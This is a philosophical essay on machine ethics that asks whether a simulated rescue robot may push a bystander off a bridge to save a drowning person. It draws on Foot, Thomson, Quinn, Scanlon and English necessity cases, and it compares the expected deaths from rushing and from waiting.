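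In Dargasz's defense, she concedes only that nobody can settle the matter conclusively, and people often have good grounds for a ranking without a complete moral theory. Nobody needs one to know that a drowning person matters more than a late parcel. She also suggests that designers could start the agent off with reasons and priorities that a wide range of ethical theories support. This would work well for the parcel case but would help much less in the dilemma, where the theories disagree.

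Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, distinguish the reason an act is right from the explanation of why it counts as a reason, which helps explain the difference. For example, one can say that it is right to donate to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying, but it takes a moral theory to explain why their dying is a reason to donate. A utilitarian might point to bad consequences, and a Kantian to a failure to respect people's dignity. They can agree completely on the reason while disagreeing about why it is one.

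This supports Dargasz's claim that people can reason morally without choosing a theory. Utilitarians and Kantians can both accept that someone's drowning is a reason to rescue them, and that someone's standing on the bridge is a reason not to barge across. But explaining why the first reason should take priority over the second seems much more likely to require a theory, or at least something beyond those two facts, because utilitarians and Kantians would compare the reasons differently.

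### What "justified" can mean

The two meanings of "sound" roughly match a distinction Baum and colleagues draw between a justified act, which the agent's own reasons support, and a justifiable act, which the real reasons support. They also call these internal and external justification.

An act can be justified without being justifiable, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a lifeguard whom the agent can't see is about to reach the person in the water. The reasons the agent has may favour pushing, but the full set of reasons doesn't, so the push is justified but not justifiable. Or suppose the bridge is about to collapse onto rocks, and the person standing on it would be safer in the water. An agent that doesn't know this lacks the best reason to push, so the push could be justifiable without being justified.

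Internal justification is fairly easy to achieve. An agent that has learned to rescue people, but has never learned that there is anything wrong with pushing them, has no reason against the push, so its pushes are internally justified because it was taught so poorly. Baum and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that the feedback teaches the agent good reasons, and they say that on this assumption its actions will be both justified and justifiable. But the assumption then provides all the support that the third premise was supposed to provide.

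They propose to set aside the question of what is right, but their definition also makes that hard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a simple view on which what someone ought to do depends on how all the reasons for and against each option compare. If that view is correct, anyone who showed that the reasons overall favour the push would already have answered the question of whether it is right.

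Knoks and Slavkovik use "justified" differently again. They treat "right", "permissible" and "required" as verdicts on acts, but group "justified" with words such as "fitting" and "warranted", which apply to how an agent responds to a situation. For example, it is fitting to donate to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying, but not to donate because most doctors have brown eyes. The agent's reasoning does contribute to the justification here, which suits Dargasz's view better than that of Babic and colleagues. But Knoks and Slavkovik also call it unjustified to keep a dinner date while a child drowns, so whether a response is fitting still depends on how the reasons compare.

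An act is permissible if it is not wrong, and required if it is the only permissible option. An excused act is wrong, but the person who did it is not to blame, perhaps because they panicked. So if the push is required, waiting is wrong, and if the push is merely excused, the agent should have waited. A human rescuer who barges across the bridge in a split second might well deserve an excuse, but a designer who has had months to think about the case can't claim the same one.

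All these verdicts can change with the information we consider. The philosopher Derek Parfit called a verdict fact-relative if it depends on all the relevant facts, and evidence-relative if it depends on what the available evidence supports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the contrast with a case of Judith Thomson's, in which flipping a light switch at home will, by an unforeseeable coincidence, badly burn a neighbour. You ought not to flip the switch given all the facts, but you may given what you know. We look for fact-relative verdicts when we deliberate or ask for advice, while evidence-relative verdicts are more closely connected with blame.

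In the hidden lifeguard case, the push is wrong relative to the facts but may be permissible relative to the evidence. Dargasz's assumption that the moral judge doesn't know how long the drowning person has left also makes most sense as a point about evidence. Still, an evidence-relative verdict depends on a moral standard as well as the evidence. If the agent's ranking is wrong, better sensors or more facts about the river wouldn't correct it.

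### Whether both rankings could be acceptable

Dargasz's best reply is to weaken the standard for "justifiable". Perhaps an act is justifiable if a reasonable person could choose it after considering all the reasons, even if another reasonable person would choose differently. The twin agents would then pose no problem, because both would act justifiably even though one pushes and the other waits.

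The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a standard principle that an option is permissible as long as no alternative has stronger reasons behind it. On this principle, if the reason to rescue and the reason not to push are equally strong, the agent may either push or refrain. Many moral choices seem to work this way.

The reply would be fragile if it relied on an exact tie. If each reason had a weight of 5 and one of them rose to 5.001, only one option would remain permissible. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that reasons can also be on a par, which is a rougher kind of equality that small changes don't normally upset. The encyclopedia's example is a choice between respecting Jerry's right not to be beaten up and beating him up to save five lives. If the reasons are on a par, both options are permissible, and they may well remain so if the beating would save six. The reasons on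 the bridge may be on a par too, in which case both options would remain permissible if the drop were slightly longer or the swimmer slightly weaker.

Another version of the reply gives each reason two weights. A reason's justifying weight is its power to make an act permissible, and its requiring weight is its power to make an act required. For example, the pleasure of eating out can make it permissible to buy dinner with money that would have fed several hungry children, but it doesn't make buying dinner required. Similarly, the danger to the person in the water might have enough justifying weight to permit the push but not enough requiring weight to rule out waiting. Berker argues against this distinction between two weights in *A Reason Itself Neither Requires nor Permits*, but the appeal to parity doesn't depend on it.

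Babic and colleagues offer some support when they say that justifications are typically not unique, just as different lines of legal argument can lead to the same decision. When the ranking in Jahn and colleagues' design doesn't resolve a conflict, the moral reasoning component forwards both options as permissible.

The reply is reasonable, but it implies that refusing to push is justifiable too. Calling the push justifiable would then give nobody a reason to build a robot that pushes rather than one that waits. Dargasz would also have to give up her suggestion that morality may demand the rescue, and stop describing an agent that puts not pushing first as needing correction. And if waiting was permissible, Baum and colleagues' agent made no mistake by waiting, so the judge who corrected it was only passing on a preference.

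The reply also fits the agent's own reasoning badly. An agent with the fixed ranking concludes that it must push, not just that it may. If the push is only permissible, the agent has acted acceptably on the basis of a false conclusion about its duty, which is awkward for an argument that starts from the quality of its reasoning. The theory without a ranking would fit better, since it leaves both options open. One could keep the ranking as a policy so that people know what to expect of the robot, but predictability would justify the opposite ranking equally well.

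The reply also doesn't avoid the moral question, although it makes it easier. Dargasz still has to show that the reason to rescue isn't outweighed by the reason not to push, but no longer that it outweighs that reason. Disagreement among reasonable people doesn't show this, because one side may be wrong. And the reply needs some limit to exclude the judge who puts parcels first, which brings back a standard that doesn't depend on anybody's approval.

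Applying the reply to a ranking, rather than a single choice, raises a further problem. Knoks and Slavkovik criticise a different machine-ethics system for giving its values one fixed order, because philosophers generally accept that which of two moral considerations matters more can change with the situation. In their example, saving a child matters more than keeping a promise, but it might not in every case. The same criticism applies here. A reasonable person might push when the person on the bridge will probably keep their footing, but it doesn't follow that a reasonable person could adopt a rule that also covers pushes that are almost certain to kill and barely improve the chance of a rescue.

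### What could be said to the person pushed

So far we have asked whether the reasons, taken together, support the push. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon instead asks, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), whether we could justify an act to each person it affects. On his view, an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. To find out whether someone could reasonably reject a principle, we compare individuals' objections to it with individuals' objections to the alternatives, taking them one person at a time rather than adding them up.

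The test suits the bridge case well because there is only one person on each side, so no objections need to be added up. In the footbridge case, the rule against adding up objections means the five people on the track can't simply combine their claims against the man on the footbridge.

Suppose the person climbs out of the river and asks why the robot pushed them. The robot could answer that there was someone on the bridge and someone in the water, that its duties clashed, and that the duty to rescue ranked higher. This explanation would be accurate and unusually clear for a machine, but it would leave out why the person's safety ranked lower, which is what they want to know.

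Babic and colleagues discuss a similar complaint from Tom, a patient whom an algorithm has placed low on a waiting list for a kidney. They think he is owed moral reasons rather than a technical account of the algorithm's output. These might include how much each patient needs a kidney, how likely each transplant is to succeed, and an assurance that his race played no part. They think that giving such reasons is a way of respecting the person who loses out, even if the decision doesn't change. They also doubt that anyone should leave this task to a machine, at least at present. On that view, the robot's designers would have to answer the person pushed off the bridge themselves.

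A rule to push whenever somebody is in the water and the duties clash would be hard to defend to the person pushed. That person could object that the rule exposed them to drowning even when the robot had time to wait, and that a more careful rule would have left nobody worse off. This seems a reasonable ground for rejecting the rule.

A narrower principle would be harder to reject. Suppose it allowed a push only if waiting would let someone die, a fall was unlikely, and the rescuer could pull out anyone who fell. The designers could then tell the person who was pushed that someone was about to die, that the risk of the push was small, and that they had good reason to think they could get the person out. They could add that the same principle would have protected that person if they had been the one in the water. The person might still be furious. But they would be objecting to a fright, perhaps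 a soaking and a small chance of something worse, while the person in the water could object that forbidding such pushes would leave them to die.

If the fall is certain and fatal, that answer no longer works. Each person then stands to lose their life, and the one on the bridge can also object that they were safe until the robot intervened. The designers would need to explain why this makes no difference, and it isn't enough to point out that the other person was drowning.

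Letting chance decide, as the agent without a ranking does, may not be a fair way to avoid taking sides. Babic and colleagues think a random procedure might be justifiable for distributing scarce vaccines in an emergency, but seems wrong for deciding who gets an organ in ordinary circumstances. A coin toss is most attractive when people have equal claims to the same thing. Here one person needs help and the other only needs the robot to leave them alone, so the person on the bridge could fairly ask why their safety was left to chance at all.

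An agent that waits must also be able to justify its choice to the people it affects. The drowning person's family could ask why the robot did nothing, and "we couldn't have reached them without endangering someone who was safe" is at least the right kind of answer. Whether it is good enough depends on how great the danger was and how much it matters that the robot would have caused it.

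## Whether someone may be pushed aside so that another can be saved

Foot's *Killing and Letting Die* examines how much it matters whether an agent causes a death, using two stories about a rescue party in a jeep. In Rescue I, the party is racing to save five people from the incoming tide when it hears of one more person, threatened by some other disaster. There is no time to save everybody, so the party drives on and leaves him to die. In Rescue II, the party is again racing to save the five, but a man is stuck on the narrow, rocky road, and the party can get through only by driving over him. If it stops, he will eventually be all right, but the five will drown.

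In both stories, driving on leaves one person dead and five alive. Foot thinks the party may drive on in Rescue I but must stop in Rescue II.

The bridge case closely resembles Rescue II, except that one person needs saving instead of five. The person on the bridge, like the man on the road, is in danger only from the rescuer. If saving five lives doesn't justify driving over the man, it is hard to see how saving one could justify an equally deadly push. But driving over the man is certain to kill him, and Foot's reasons show how much that certainty matters.

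### Starting a danger and letting one run

Foot bases her verdict on who began, or kept going, the sequence of events that led to the death. Someone who poisons a drink is the agent of the death that follows, but someone who fails to save the victim of an accident usually isn't. She doesn't rely on the words "kill" and "let die" because she finds them too loose. For example, turning off a respirator might count as killing, but it seems morally the same as allowing the patient to die.

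The robot does harm if it steps onto the occupied square, because pushing the person standing there starts the events that may drown them. Waiting instead allows harm, since the events that endanger the other person began when that person fell in.

In a 1989 article on doing and allowing, Warren Quinn imagined a rescue train running on automatic control, with a man trapped on the track ahead. The person in the cab could brake, but lets the train run the man over because it is on its way to save five others. Quinn thought this counted as doing harm, since the person wants the train to keep moving forward, which is what kills the man. By this reasoning, designers could not defend a robot that was already rolling by saying that it merely failed to brake.

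Foot explains why the distinction matters by appealing to people's rights against interference and the rights they sometimes have to help. Interfering with someone usually takes more justification than not helping them. The person on the bridge has a right against interference, while the drowning person has at most a right to help. Quinn explains the difference by arguing that people must have the main say over what others do to their bodies, or their bodies wouldn't really be their own.

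James Rachels used a story about a child in a bathtub to argue that the distinction makes no difference. In one version somebody pushes the child's head under the water, and in the other somebody finds the child drowning and doesn't pull him out. Both seem equally bad. Foot agrees, but says this is because we have a serious duty to save a drowning child as well as a duty not to drown one. Two wrongs can be equally bad in one situation but not in another. The person by the bathtub has no good reason not to help, whereas an agent that waits at the bridge has one, because it can only save the drowning person by pushing somebody else off. In *Killing John to Save Mary*, Frowe similarly rejects Michael Tooley's argument that starting a causal process is morally equivalent to not interfering with one.

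Foot doesn't think that non-interference always takes priority. She accepts Elizabeth Anscombe's example of destroying somebody's house to stop a fire from spreading. But the party in the jeep may not start a *fatal* sequence. If the person on the bridge gets soaked and the agent pulls them straight out, they have lost much less than the owner of the house, although the agent has interfered with their body rather than their property.

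### Whether the fall is only a side effect

A defender of the push might reply that the agent doesn't want anyone to fall, but Foot doubts that this is enough to justify it. She says we may not knowingly expose one person to deadly fumes while manufacturing something that would save many, even if the poisoning were only a side effect.

The doctrine of double effect, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* describes it, is more favourable to the push because it is more lenient about harm caused as a side effect than about harm used as a means. It usually also requires the good to be in proportion to the harm.

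A rescuer who shoves someone out of the way needs that person to move, but doesn't need them to fall into the water. Can the rescuer intend the move and merely foresee the fall? Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* gives an example of how doubtful such claims can be. A fat man leading a party of cavers gets stuck in the mouth of the cave, trapping the others behind him while floodwater rises. They have a stick of dynamite. It would be very odd for them to say they intended only to blast him out of the hole and merely foresaw that he would die.

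McMahan (1994) describes the general problem in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*: if people intend only what is strictly necessary for their purposes, described as narrowly as possible, the doctrine permits almost anything.

Quinn proposed a repair in a companion article, also from 1989. He asked whether the agent deliberately involves the victim in something because their involvement serves its purpose. An agent may do this to exploit the victim's presence, as with the man on the footbridge, or to remove an obstacle that the victim presents. Quinn thought that exploiting people was harder to justify than removing them. A deliberate shove on the bridge removes an obstacle, so on his view it needs a special justification, but not as strong a one as the push in the footbridge case. (McMahan's article is a critique of Quinn's proposal.)

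On Baum and colleagues' grid, the simulated agent moves onto an occupied square as easily as onto an empty one, so it may not be removing an obstacle when it pushes the person off the bridge. Only its duty not to push held it back, and once the rescue overrides that duty, the person's presence no longer affects how it moves.

However we describe the agent's intention, the push must still meet the proportionality condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) discusses lesser-evil justifications, in which a sufficiently important good overrides someone's right not to be harmed. Because the person still has that right, the good achieved must substantially outweigh the harm done, and killing one innocent person seems proportionate only if it saves considerably more people.

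If a push is certain to kill one person and would save only one other, the good does not outweigh the harm, so the push fails the doctrine of double effect even if the death is purely a side effect. If the push would only soak and frighten the person, the good far outweighs the harm and the push passes easily.

### A bridge that holds one person

Thomson (1991), in *Self-Defense*, describes a very similar case. A villain is shooting at you, and your only escape is across a bridge that can hold just one person. A man is already on the bridge, and if you rush onto it, he will topple into the valley below. Thomson thinks you are clearly not permitted to go.

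Thomson calls this riding roughshod over a bystander, and distinguishes it from making someone a substitute victim and from using someone as equipment. She thinks it is generally no better than the other two. If you are working on a subway track and a train is coming, you might drag another worker out of an alcove and take his place, crush him by forcing your way in beside him, or shove him in front of the train to stop it. She thinks these are equally bad. Someone who rides roughshod over a person behaves as if that person weren't there, which she thinks is just as disrespectful as using them.

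The agent on the grid behaves in exactly this way. When the fall was certain to be fatal, the only advantage the push kept over the footbridge case was that the person on the bridge is not being used. If Thomson is right, pointing this out hardly helps.

Thomson also thinks it is a mistake to judge whether an act is permissible by the agent's intentions. She imagines a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a munitions factory next to a children's hospital. According to the doctrine of double effect, we should tell him that it depends on whether he would be aiming at the factory or at the children. She finds it absurd that he should have to examine his own intentions to find the answer. In her view, a bad intention shows that someone is at fault, but what they do may still be permissible. In another of her examples, Alfred gives his dying wife what he believes is poison, but it is in fact the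 only cure for her illness. Thomson thinks he may give it to her, even though his intention makes him a terrible husband.

In the bridge case, this means that whether a robot may knock someone down in given circumstances does not depend on whether it is rushing to a rescue or to deliver its parcel. Baum, Köhl and Schmidt suggest, by contrast, that permissibility can depend on why a system acted.

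Thomson's own explanation is that everyone has a right not to be killed, which another person's need doesn't take away. The man on the bridge had nothing to do with the danger you are in, so he keeps that right even if you can save yourself only by killing him. She limits this to killing one person to save another, so she doesn't rule out a push that is unlikely to kill.

The robot has a weaker case than Thomson's runner in one respect, because the runner is trying to save his own life. Some philosophers, including Jonathan Quong, think people may give extra weight to their own lives, or to the lives of people close to them, even when this means harming someone innocent. A delivery robot can't appeal to this view because it has no life of its own at stake and, as far as we know, no special tie to the person in the water.

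### Whether obstructors have weaker protection

Thomson classes the man on her bridge as a bystander. She says a person is clearly a bystander if they play no causal part in the danger to someone else. But the man does seem to play a part, because the runner could escape if the man weren't there.

Helen Frowe objects to Thomson's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. If someone maliciously blocks your way out of a burning building, it seems obvious that you may use force against them. On Thomson's account, however, people are liable to defensive force because of their causal role, not their fault, which is why she lets you kill an innocent man who is about to fall on you. An innocent person blocking the exit plays the same causal role as a malicious one. So Thomson ought to allow force against both or neither, yet she forbids it against innocent obstructors.

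Jeff McMahan and Michael Otsuka avoid this problem by making moral responsibility the test. A malicious obstructor loses their protection because they are responsible for the danger, but someone who happened to be walking across a bridge when a stranger fell in is not responsible and keeps it. Otsuka must also protect an innocent man who is about to fall on you, which many people find too restrictive. On this view, the obstructor in the bridge case has the same protection as anyone watching from the shore.

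Gerhard Øverland takes a middle position in *Moral Obstacles* (2014). He focuses on the circumstances of the people who would be harmed, whereas double effect concerns the intentions of the person harming them. He thought that people whose mere presence imposes a burden on others have weaker protection than bystanders, and that they have a duty to take on some of that burden. This seems reasonable if the burden is small. A person on a narrow bridge may well owe it to someone who is drowning to step back or put up with a hard knock, but that doesn't establish a duty to die.

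It is also unclear who is imposing on whom. Quong thinks our rights against being killed are more stringent when the killing uses our bodies or property. If someone on a bridge has a claim to the spot where they stand, the agent needs something of theirs to get across, and pushing them aside begins to look like a way of using them after all. The strength of that claim varies. A pedestrian halfway across has as much right to be there as anyone, but an angler who has set up a chair on the only route to the lifeboat has a much weaker claim, at least once the alarm has gone off.

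The obstructor's knowledge matters too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which Jimmy is drowning and Sally could easily pull him out, but she doesn't want to get her shoes wet. Jimmy can save himself by throwing a rock that knocks her into the river, where piranhas will eat one of her fingers. Sally wasn't required to give up a finger to save him, but some writers think that by refusing an easy rescue she has made herself liable to lose one.

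Someone on the bridge who sees the person in the water, hears the rescuer coming and refuses to move is in much the same position as Sally. They could easily have helped save a life, so they have little reason to complain if they are pushed in and get soaked. The person in the bridge case has probably not refused to help, and may not even have noticed that anyone has fallen in.

### The man on the rope ladder

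Something like the bridge case reportedly happened in 1987, when the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank at Zeebrugge in Belgium. An army corporal told the inquest that he and dozens of other people were in the water near the foot of a rope ladder. A young man, petrified by cold or fear, had blocked the ladder for at least ten minutes. The corporal eventually told people to push him off. Nobody saw the young man again, and the corporal and many others climbed to safety.

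Lord Justice Brooke discusses the incident in *Re A (Conjoined Twins)* (2001), an English case about whether surgeons could separate two babies when the operation would save one and kill the other. No English court had ruled on what the corporal did. The main obstacle to defending him was *Dudley and Stephens*, an 1884 case about shipwrecked sailors who killed a boy and ate him. The judges in that case refused to accept necessity as a defence, partly because they didn't see who could decide which life should be sacrificed.

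Brooke quotes two reasons the legal scholar John Smith gave for treating the ladder differently. First, nobody had to choose a victim, because the young man's immobility had settled who it would be. Second, although he wasn't at fault, he was stopping other people from going where they had a right and a very urgent need to go.

Both reasons apply to the bridge case. Only one person is in the way, and they are blocking a route the rescuer is entitled to use. However, Smith's reasons leave out the fact that dozens of people were about to drown, which is probably the main reason the corporal's order seems right. Another legal scholar, Andrew Ashworth, does consider the numbers, and sees a strong social interest in saving more people when the choice is urgent. The Law Commission, which advises on reforming English law, went further in 1993. It said the law couldn't consider a defence of this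 kind unless the harm avoided was greater than the harm done. Exchanging one life for another would fail that test.

An older test by the Victorian judge James Stephen is more lenient. It requires that the act be needed to avoid an inevitable and irreparable evil, that it go no further than is reasonably necessary, and that the evil inflicted be "not disproportionate" to the evil avoided. Killing one person to save another might barely meet this test. Brooke relied on it to allow the operation on the twins, which ended one twin's life to save the other's.

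But the weaker twin, whom the court called Mary, had almost no working heart or lungs and lived on her sister Jodie's blood. Without surgery, both would probably have died within months. The most important difference in the bridge case is that the person on the bridge will be perfectly all right if the agent leaves them alone.

In *My Talk about the Conjoined Twins case*, Brooke (2015) recalls that the three judges agreed on the outcome but gave different reasons. Lord Justice Ward thought that the doctors could come to Jodie's defence, just as someone might lawfully kill a six-year-old who was firing a machine gun at his classmates. Lord Justice Walker reasoned that Mary's death was not the purpose of the surgery, and that she would die because her body had never been viable on its own.

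Neither argument does much to justify the push. Ward's applies only if the person sacrificed is killing somebody, but on the bridge the river threatens the drowning person. Walker's applies only if the victim couldn't have lived anyway. The ladder case remains the better precedent, but only when many people are in the water.

### Calling out, squeezing past and waiting

All the arguments for pushing assume that the agent has no gentler way across. Thomson makes the same assumption about self-defence. If a murderous driver is trying to run you over and you could stop him by waving your anti-tank gun and shouting, you may not blow up his truck. Brooke quotes the thirteenth-century jurist Bracton as saying that someone who kills when they could have escaped without killing is guilty of homicide. If we owe an attacker this restraint, we owe an innocent pedestrian at least as much.

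A push is unjustified if calling out would clear the bridge, if the agent could squeeze past or take another route, or if it could wait and still arrive in time. It is also unjustified if the drowning person is already beyond saving. If the agent has to make contact, it should be as gentle as it can, for example by nudging someone against the railing rather than running into them at full speed.

The agent should also consider taking the loss itself. In *The Limits of Self-Defense*, McMahan discusses a victim who can either break an attacker's arm or do a smaller harm to an innocent bystander as a side effect. He thinks the victim should break the arm, even though this does more harm overall, because it matters who suffers the harm as well as how much there is. The choice is even easier for a robot that could reach the drowning person by dropping its parcel in the river, or by driving into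 the water and wrecking itself. It should do that before it risks anyone's life.

The simulated agent has very few of these options, and in particular it can't call out. This is reasonable in a small simulation designed to test whether an agent can learn to rank two duties. But a human rescuer would shout first, and in most real cases "Someone's drowning, let me through!" would probably end the dilemma. So even if the push is justified in the simulation, the same push may not be justified for a robot that can call out.

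Calling out can also change the moral position of the person who hears it. If they understand and refuse to move, they become partly responsible for the danger, like Sally on the riverbank. If they are too frightened to move, like the young man on the ladder, they haven't refused anything and lose none of their protection. An agent that can't tell which is the case should assume the person is frightened.

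Philosophers' examples tend to make waiting look worse than it usually is. Foot says that her trapped cavers should obviously sit down and wait until the fat man grows thin, but that philosophers have added rising floodwater to the example. The corporal spent ten minutes at the foot of the ladder, which shows what real necessity can look like. Dargasz's agent, which counts a single step's pause as a failure to rescue, would have pushed the young man off at once.

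### The best case for pushing and the best case against

The most promising defence of the push is that the person on the bridge may already have a duty to help the drowning person. Suppose they could save the drowning person by wading into the river, and the worst they could reasonably expect was wet clothes and a bad fright. Most people would say they had a duty to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a broad view of liability on which a person is liable to a harm if they have a duty to bear it, however the duty arose. On this view, an agent that pushed them in to save a life, expecting them to suffer no more than a soaking and a fright, would be imposing a harm they had no right to refuse.

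This defence explains why the person's innocence isn't decisive, since people can have a duty to help without having done anything wrong. It doesn't depend on fine distinctions about the agent's intentions. The lesser-evil justification can also support it, because a life is worth far more than dry clothes.

One objection is that other people may not always force us to do our duty. Perhaps everyone ought to give more to charity, but a robot may not take their money without consent and give it to Oxfam. A defender could answer that the duty to rescue is special here because someone is about to die, nobody else can help, and the sacrifice is small. Many people would accept grabbing a stranger's rope to save a drowning child, even if the stranger objected. But knocking someone into a river puts their body at risk, so it is fair to ask for a better justification than for taking their rope.

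The defence also can't justify a push that will kill the person on the bridge, because hardly anybody thinks that we must give up our lives to save one stranger. It becomes weaker as the danger to that person grows.

The case against pushing is strongest when the fall would be fatal, because pushing would not reduce the number of deaths, which is what a consequentialist who counts deaths cares about. If anything, there is a small reason not to push, since people would be nervous about crossing bridges if robots pushed others off them. Consequentialism therefore permits the push at best.

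Anyone who thinks that doing harm is even slightly worse than allowing it should want the agent to wait rather than push. In the footbridge case, where pushing one man would save five, people who oppose the push have to say that the duty not to kill outweighs four extra lives, and some find this hard to believe. Here the push would save only one person, so there are no extra lives to outweigh. Someone who would push the man off the footbridge to save five could therefore consistently refuse to push here.

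These two arguments could both be right, because one is for a push that soaks someone and the other is against a push that kills them. Neither settles how to judge a push that will probably do no lasting harm but might be fatal. That depends on how large the risk is.

### What the agent owes the person it pushed

Even if the push was justified, the person pushed may still have a claim against the agent or the people responsible for it. Tadros makes the general point that people who aren't liable to harm keep their rights, so we wrong them if we harm them, even when other people's rights make the harm permissible.

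The most urgent thing the agent owes them is rescue. This duty is stronger than the agent's duty to the person who was already drowning, because the agent is the reason they are in the water. If it leaves them there and they die, it hasn't just allowed a death. In Foot's terms, it is the agent of that death. So if it has time to pull out only one of the two, it should pull out the person it pushed. (Dargasz's agent, which goes to whoever is nearest, would do so only by luck.)

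An agent that intends to meet its obligations afterwards therefore has no reason to push if the person on the bridge is sure to fall in and there will be time for only one rescue. Pushing makes sense only if there is a good chance that the person won't fall or that the agent can get both people out.

The person should also be compensated for losses such as injuries, ruined clothes or a lost phone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people widely share this intuition about those who are harmed for the sake of a greater good, but not about those who are liable to be harmed. An obstructor who heard the warning and refused to move would therefore have little claim to compensation, while an innocent one would have a good claim, even if they had a duty to accept being pushed into the water. Similarly, someone may have a duty to let rescuers borrow their boat and still expect them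 to pay for the damage. It would be harsh to charge the person who nearly drowned, so the robot's owner or operator seems the natural one to pay.

More controversially, some philosophers think that people may forcibly resist being harmed for a greater good. If so, the person on the bridge may hold on to the railing and push back, even though the robot is acting permissibly. A designer who accepts this view should make sure the robot never treats such resistance as an attack.

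A decent human rescuer would also feel regret and apologise, and we would think badly of one who didn't because the push had done more good than harm. A robot probably cannot feel regret, but its operators can. They can visit the person who was pushed, explain what happened and apologise, and they can find out whether a louder horn would have made the push unnecessary.

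## How risk, delay and ignorance change the verdict

To judge a push that will probably do no lasting harm but could kill someone, we need to know how likely the harm is and how much the push improves the drowning person's chances. Dargasz's simulations provide some of these figures by showing what her agent did when it rushed, but only one version also shows what would have happened if it had waited.

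### What happened in the simulations

In the basic version, one person walks across the bridge while another walks along the southern shore, reaches a dangerous spot and falls in. Anyone in the water drowns after 15 steps, and a collision always knocks the person on the bridge into the water. Dargasz hid the drowning timer from the agent to make the situation more realistic, then ran the trained agent through 1,000 episodes.

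Somebody was in the water in 631 of these episodes, and the agent rescued everyone. Its two duties conflicted in 44 episodes. It pushed someone in all 44 and in no others, so it followed the rule against pushing whenever nothing overrode it. It also delivered every package. The results were similar in a larger world with three bridges and four moving people, where the agent met 40 conflicts, pushed 40 times, and completed the rescue in 568 of the 577 episodes that needed one.

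Dargasz compared this agent with one trained on rewards in the basic version. She set the rewards with a method by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, which gives moral rewards just enough weight that the best policy always puts them ahead of the delivery. When the bridge was occupied, the reward-trained agent waited one step for the person to move on and then went to the rescue. Over 1,000 episodes it pushed nobody, delivered every package, and completed the rescue in all 874 episodes that needed one.

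The reward-trained agent made more rescues because it had learned where the person on the shore always fell in, so it went there and waited. The reason-based agent carried on with its delivery and often finished before anybody needed help, so its lower number of rescues doesn't mean that it left people to drown. The reward-trained agent saved everyone without pushing anyone off the bridge, which suggests that none of the 44 pushes was needed to save a life.

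In the random version, a collision has a 0.5 chance of knocking the person in, and anyone in the water may drown at any step. Dargasz started every episode in the dilemma itself, with the agent next to someone on the bridge and someone else in the water. The reason-based agent rushed every time. These are the results for each set of 1,000 episodes:

| Chance of drowning per step | Pushes | Rescues |
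|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 456 | 761 |
| 0.11 | 458 | 719 |
| 0.3 | 450 | 413 |

(Dargasz first gives the chance of drowning in the second set as 0.1, but then describes it as a change from 0.1 to 0.11. All three push counts are also lower than a 0.5 chance would usually produce in 1,000 trials, and she doesn't say why.)

The rescue figures may include episodes in which the first person drowned and the agent then pulled out the person it had pushed. Dargasz describes the figures as counting episodes in which the agent arrived in time to prevent a drowning, but her formula rewards the agent when the last person leaves the water and doesn't count how many people were saved.

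It is also unclear which map Dargasz used. She writes that she changed only the randomness and that the agent needed no retraining, but her appendix lists a 9-by-9 map with three bridges for the random version and a 7-by-7 map with one bridge for the basic version. If the appendix is right, the agent might sometimes have had an empty bridge to use instead.

In the random version, Dargasz didn't test an agent that waits. The method behind her reward-trained agent requires every action to have a single predictable result, so she couldn't use it there. Rushing led to 761 rescues in the first set, but we don't know whether waiting would have led to more or fewer.

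### Comparing a short wait with a push

A rough calculation shows what such a comparison might look like. It isn't Dargasz's, and its figures are only illustrative.

Suppose anyone in the water has a chance d of drowning at each step. Let S be the chance that the first person survives until the agent reaches them, if nothing delays the agent. Let q be the chance that rushing knocks the person on the bridge into the water. If that happens, the agent spends one step pulling them out before going on.

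- If the agent waits one step, the first person has to survive one more step. This adds S × d expected deaths.
- If the agent rushes, there is a chance q that it knocks somebody in. That person then has a chance d of drowning, and the first person has to survive one more step while the agent deals with them. This adds q × d × (1 + S) expected deaths.

Rushing is therefore better only if q is less than S/(1 + S). Since S is at most 1, that fraction is at most one half. At q = 0.5, the value in Dargasz's random version, rushing can never beat a one-step wait, because if the person falls in, the agent loses the step it was trying to save and a second person is in danger.

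For example, if d is 0.1 and S, the chance of surviving three steps, is 0.729, waiting adds 0.073 expected deaths and rushing adds 0.086. Waiting is therefore slightly better by this measure.

More dangerous water weakens the case for rushing over a one-step wait, because the first person is less likely to survive whatever the agent does, and anyone the agent knocks in faces the same danger. If d is 0.3 and the agent is still three steps away, S falls to 0.343. Waiting then adds 0.103 expected deaths, while rushing adds 0.201.

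This result depends on the two people being equally likely to drown. In a real river, someone who has just fallen in may be much less tired than someone who has been struggling for several minutes. If d is again 0.1 for the first person, but the pushed person has only a 0.01 chance of drowning before the agent pulls them out, rushing adds 0.041 expected deaths, less than the 0.073 from waiting.

The length of the wait matters even more. If the bridge takes three steps to clear, waiting adds 0.198 expected deaths, while rushing still adds only 0.086. Rushing would be better even if the collision were certain to knock the person in, because the agent would lose one step pulling them out instead of three steps waiting.

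All of this assumes that the agent can rescue the person it pushes. Suppose instead that a strong current carries away anyone who falls from the bridge before the agent can rescue them. Every fall is then fatal, so rushing adds q expected deaths. The table shows how low q must be for rushing to be better, with d at 0.1 and S at 0.729.

| Time until the bridge clears | Deaths added by waiting | Rushing is better if the pushed person can be pulled out and q is | Rushing is better if the pushed person is beyond rescue and q is |
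|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.073 | below 0.42 | below 0.07 |
| Two steps | 0.139 | below 0.80 | below 0.14 |
| Three steps | 0.198 | anything | below 0.20 |
| Never | 0.729 | anything | below 0.73 |

If the fall has an even chance of being fatal, rushing reduces expected deaths only if the bridge will stay blocked for a long time. An agent that always rushes gets some of these cases right and others badly wrong.

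The agent may not know how long the bridge will be blocked. If the person on it has an even chance of moving off at each step, waiting until they do would add 0.133 expected deaths, so rushing is again better if the agent can pull that person out of the water. The agent therefore needs to know how dangerous the water is and whether the person is walking briskly to the other side or has frozen with fear.

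### Whether ignorance favours the rescue

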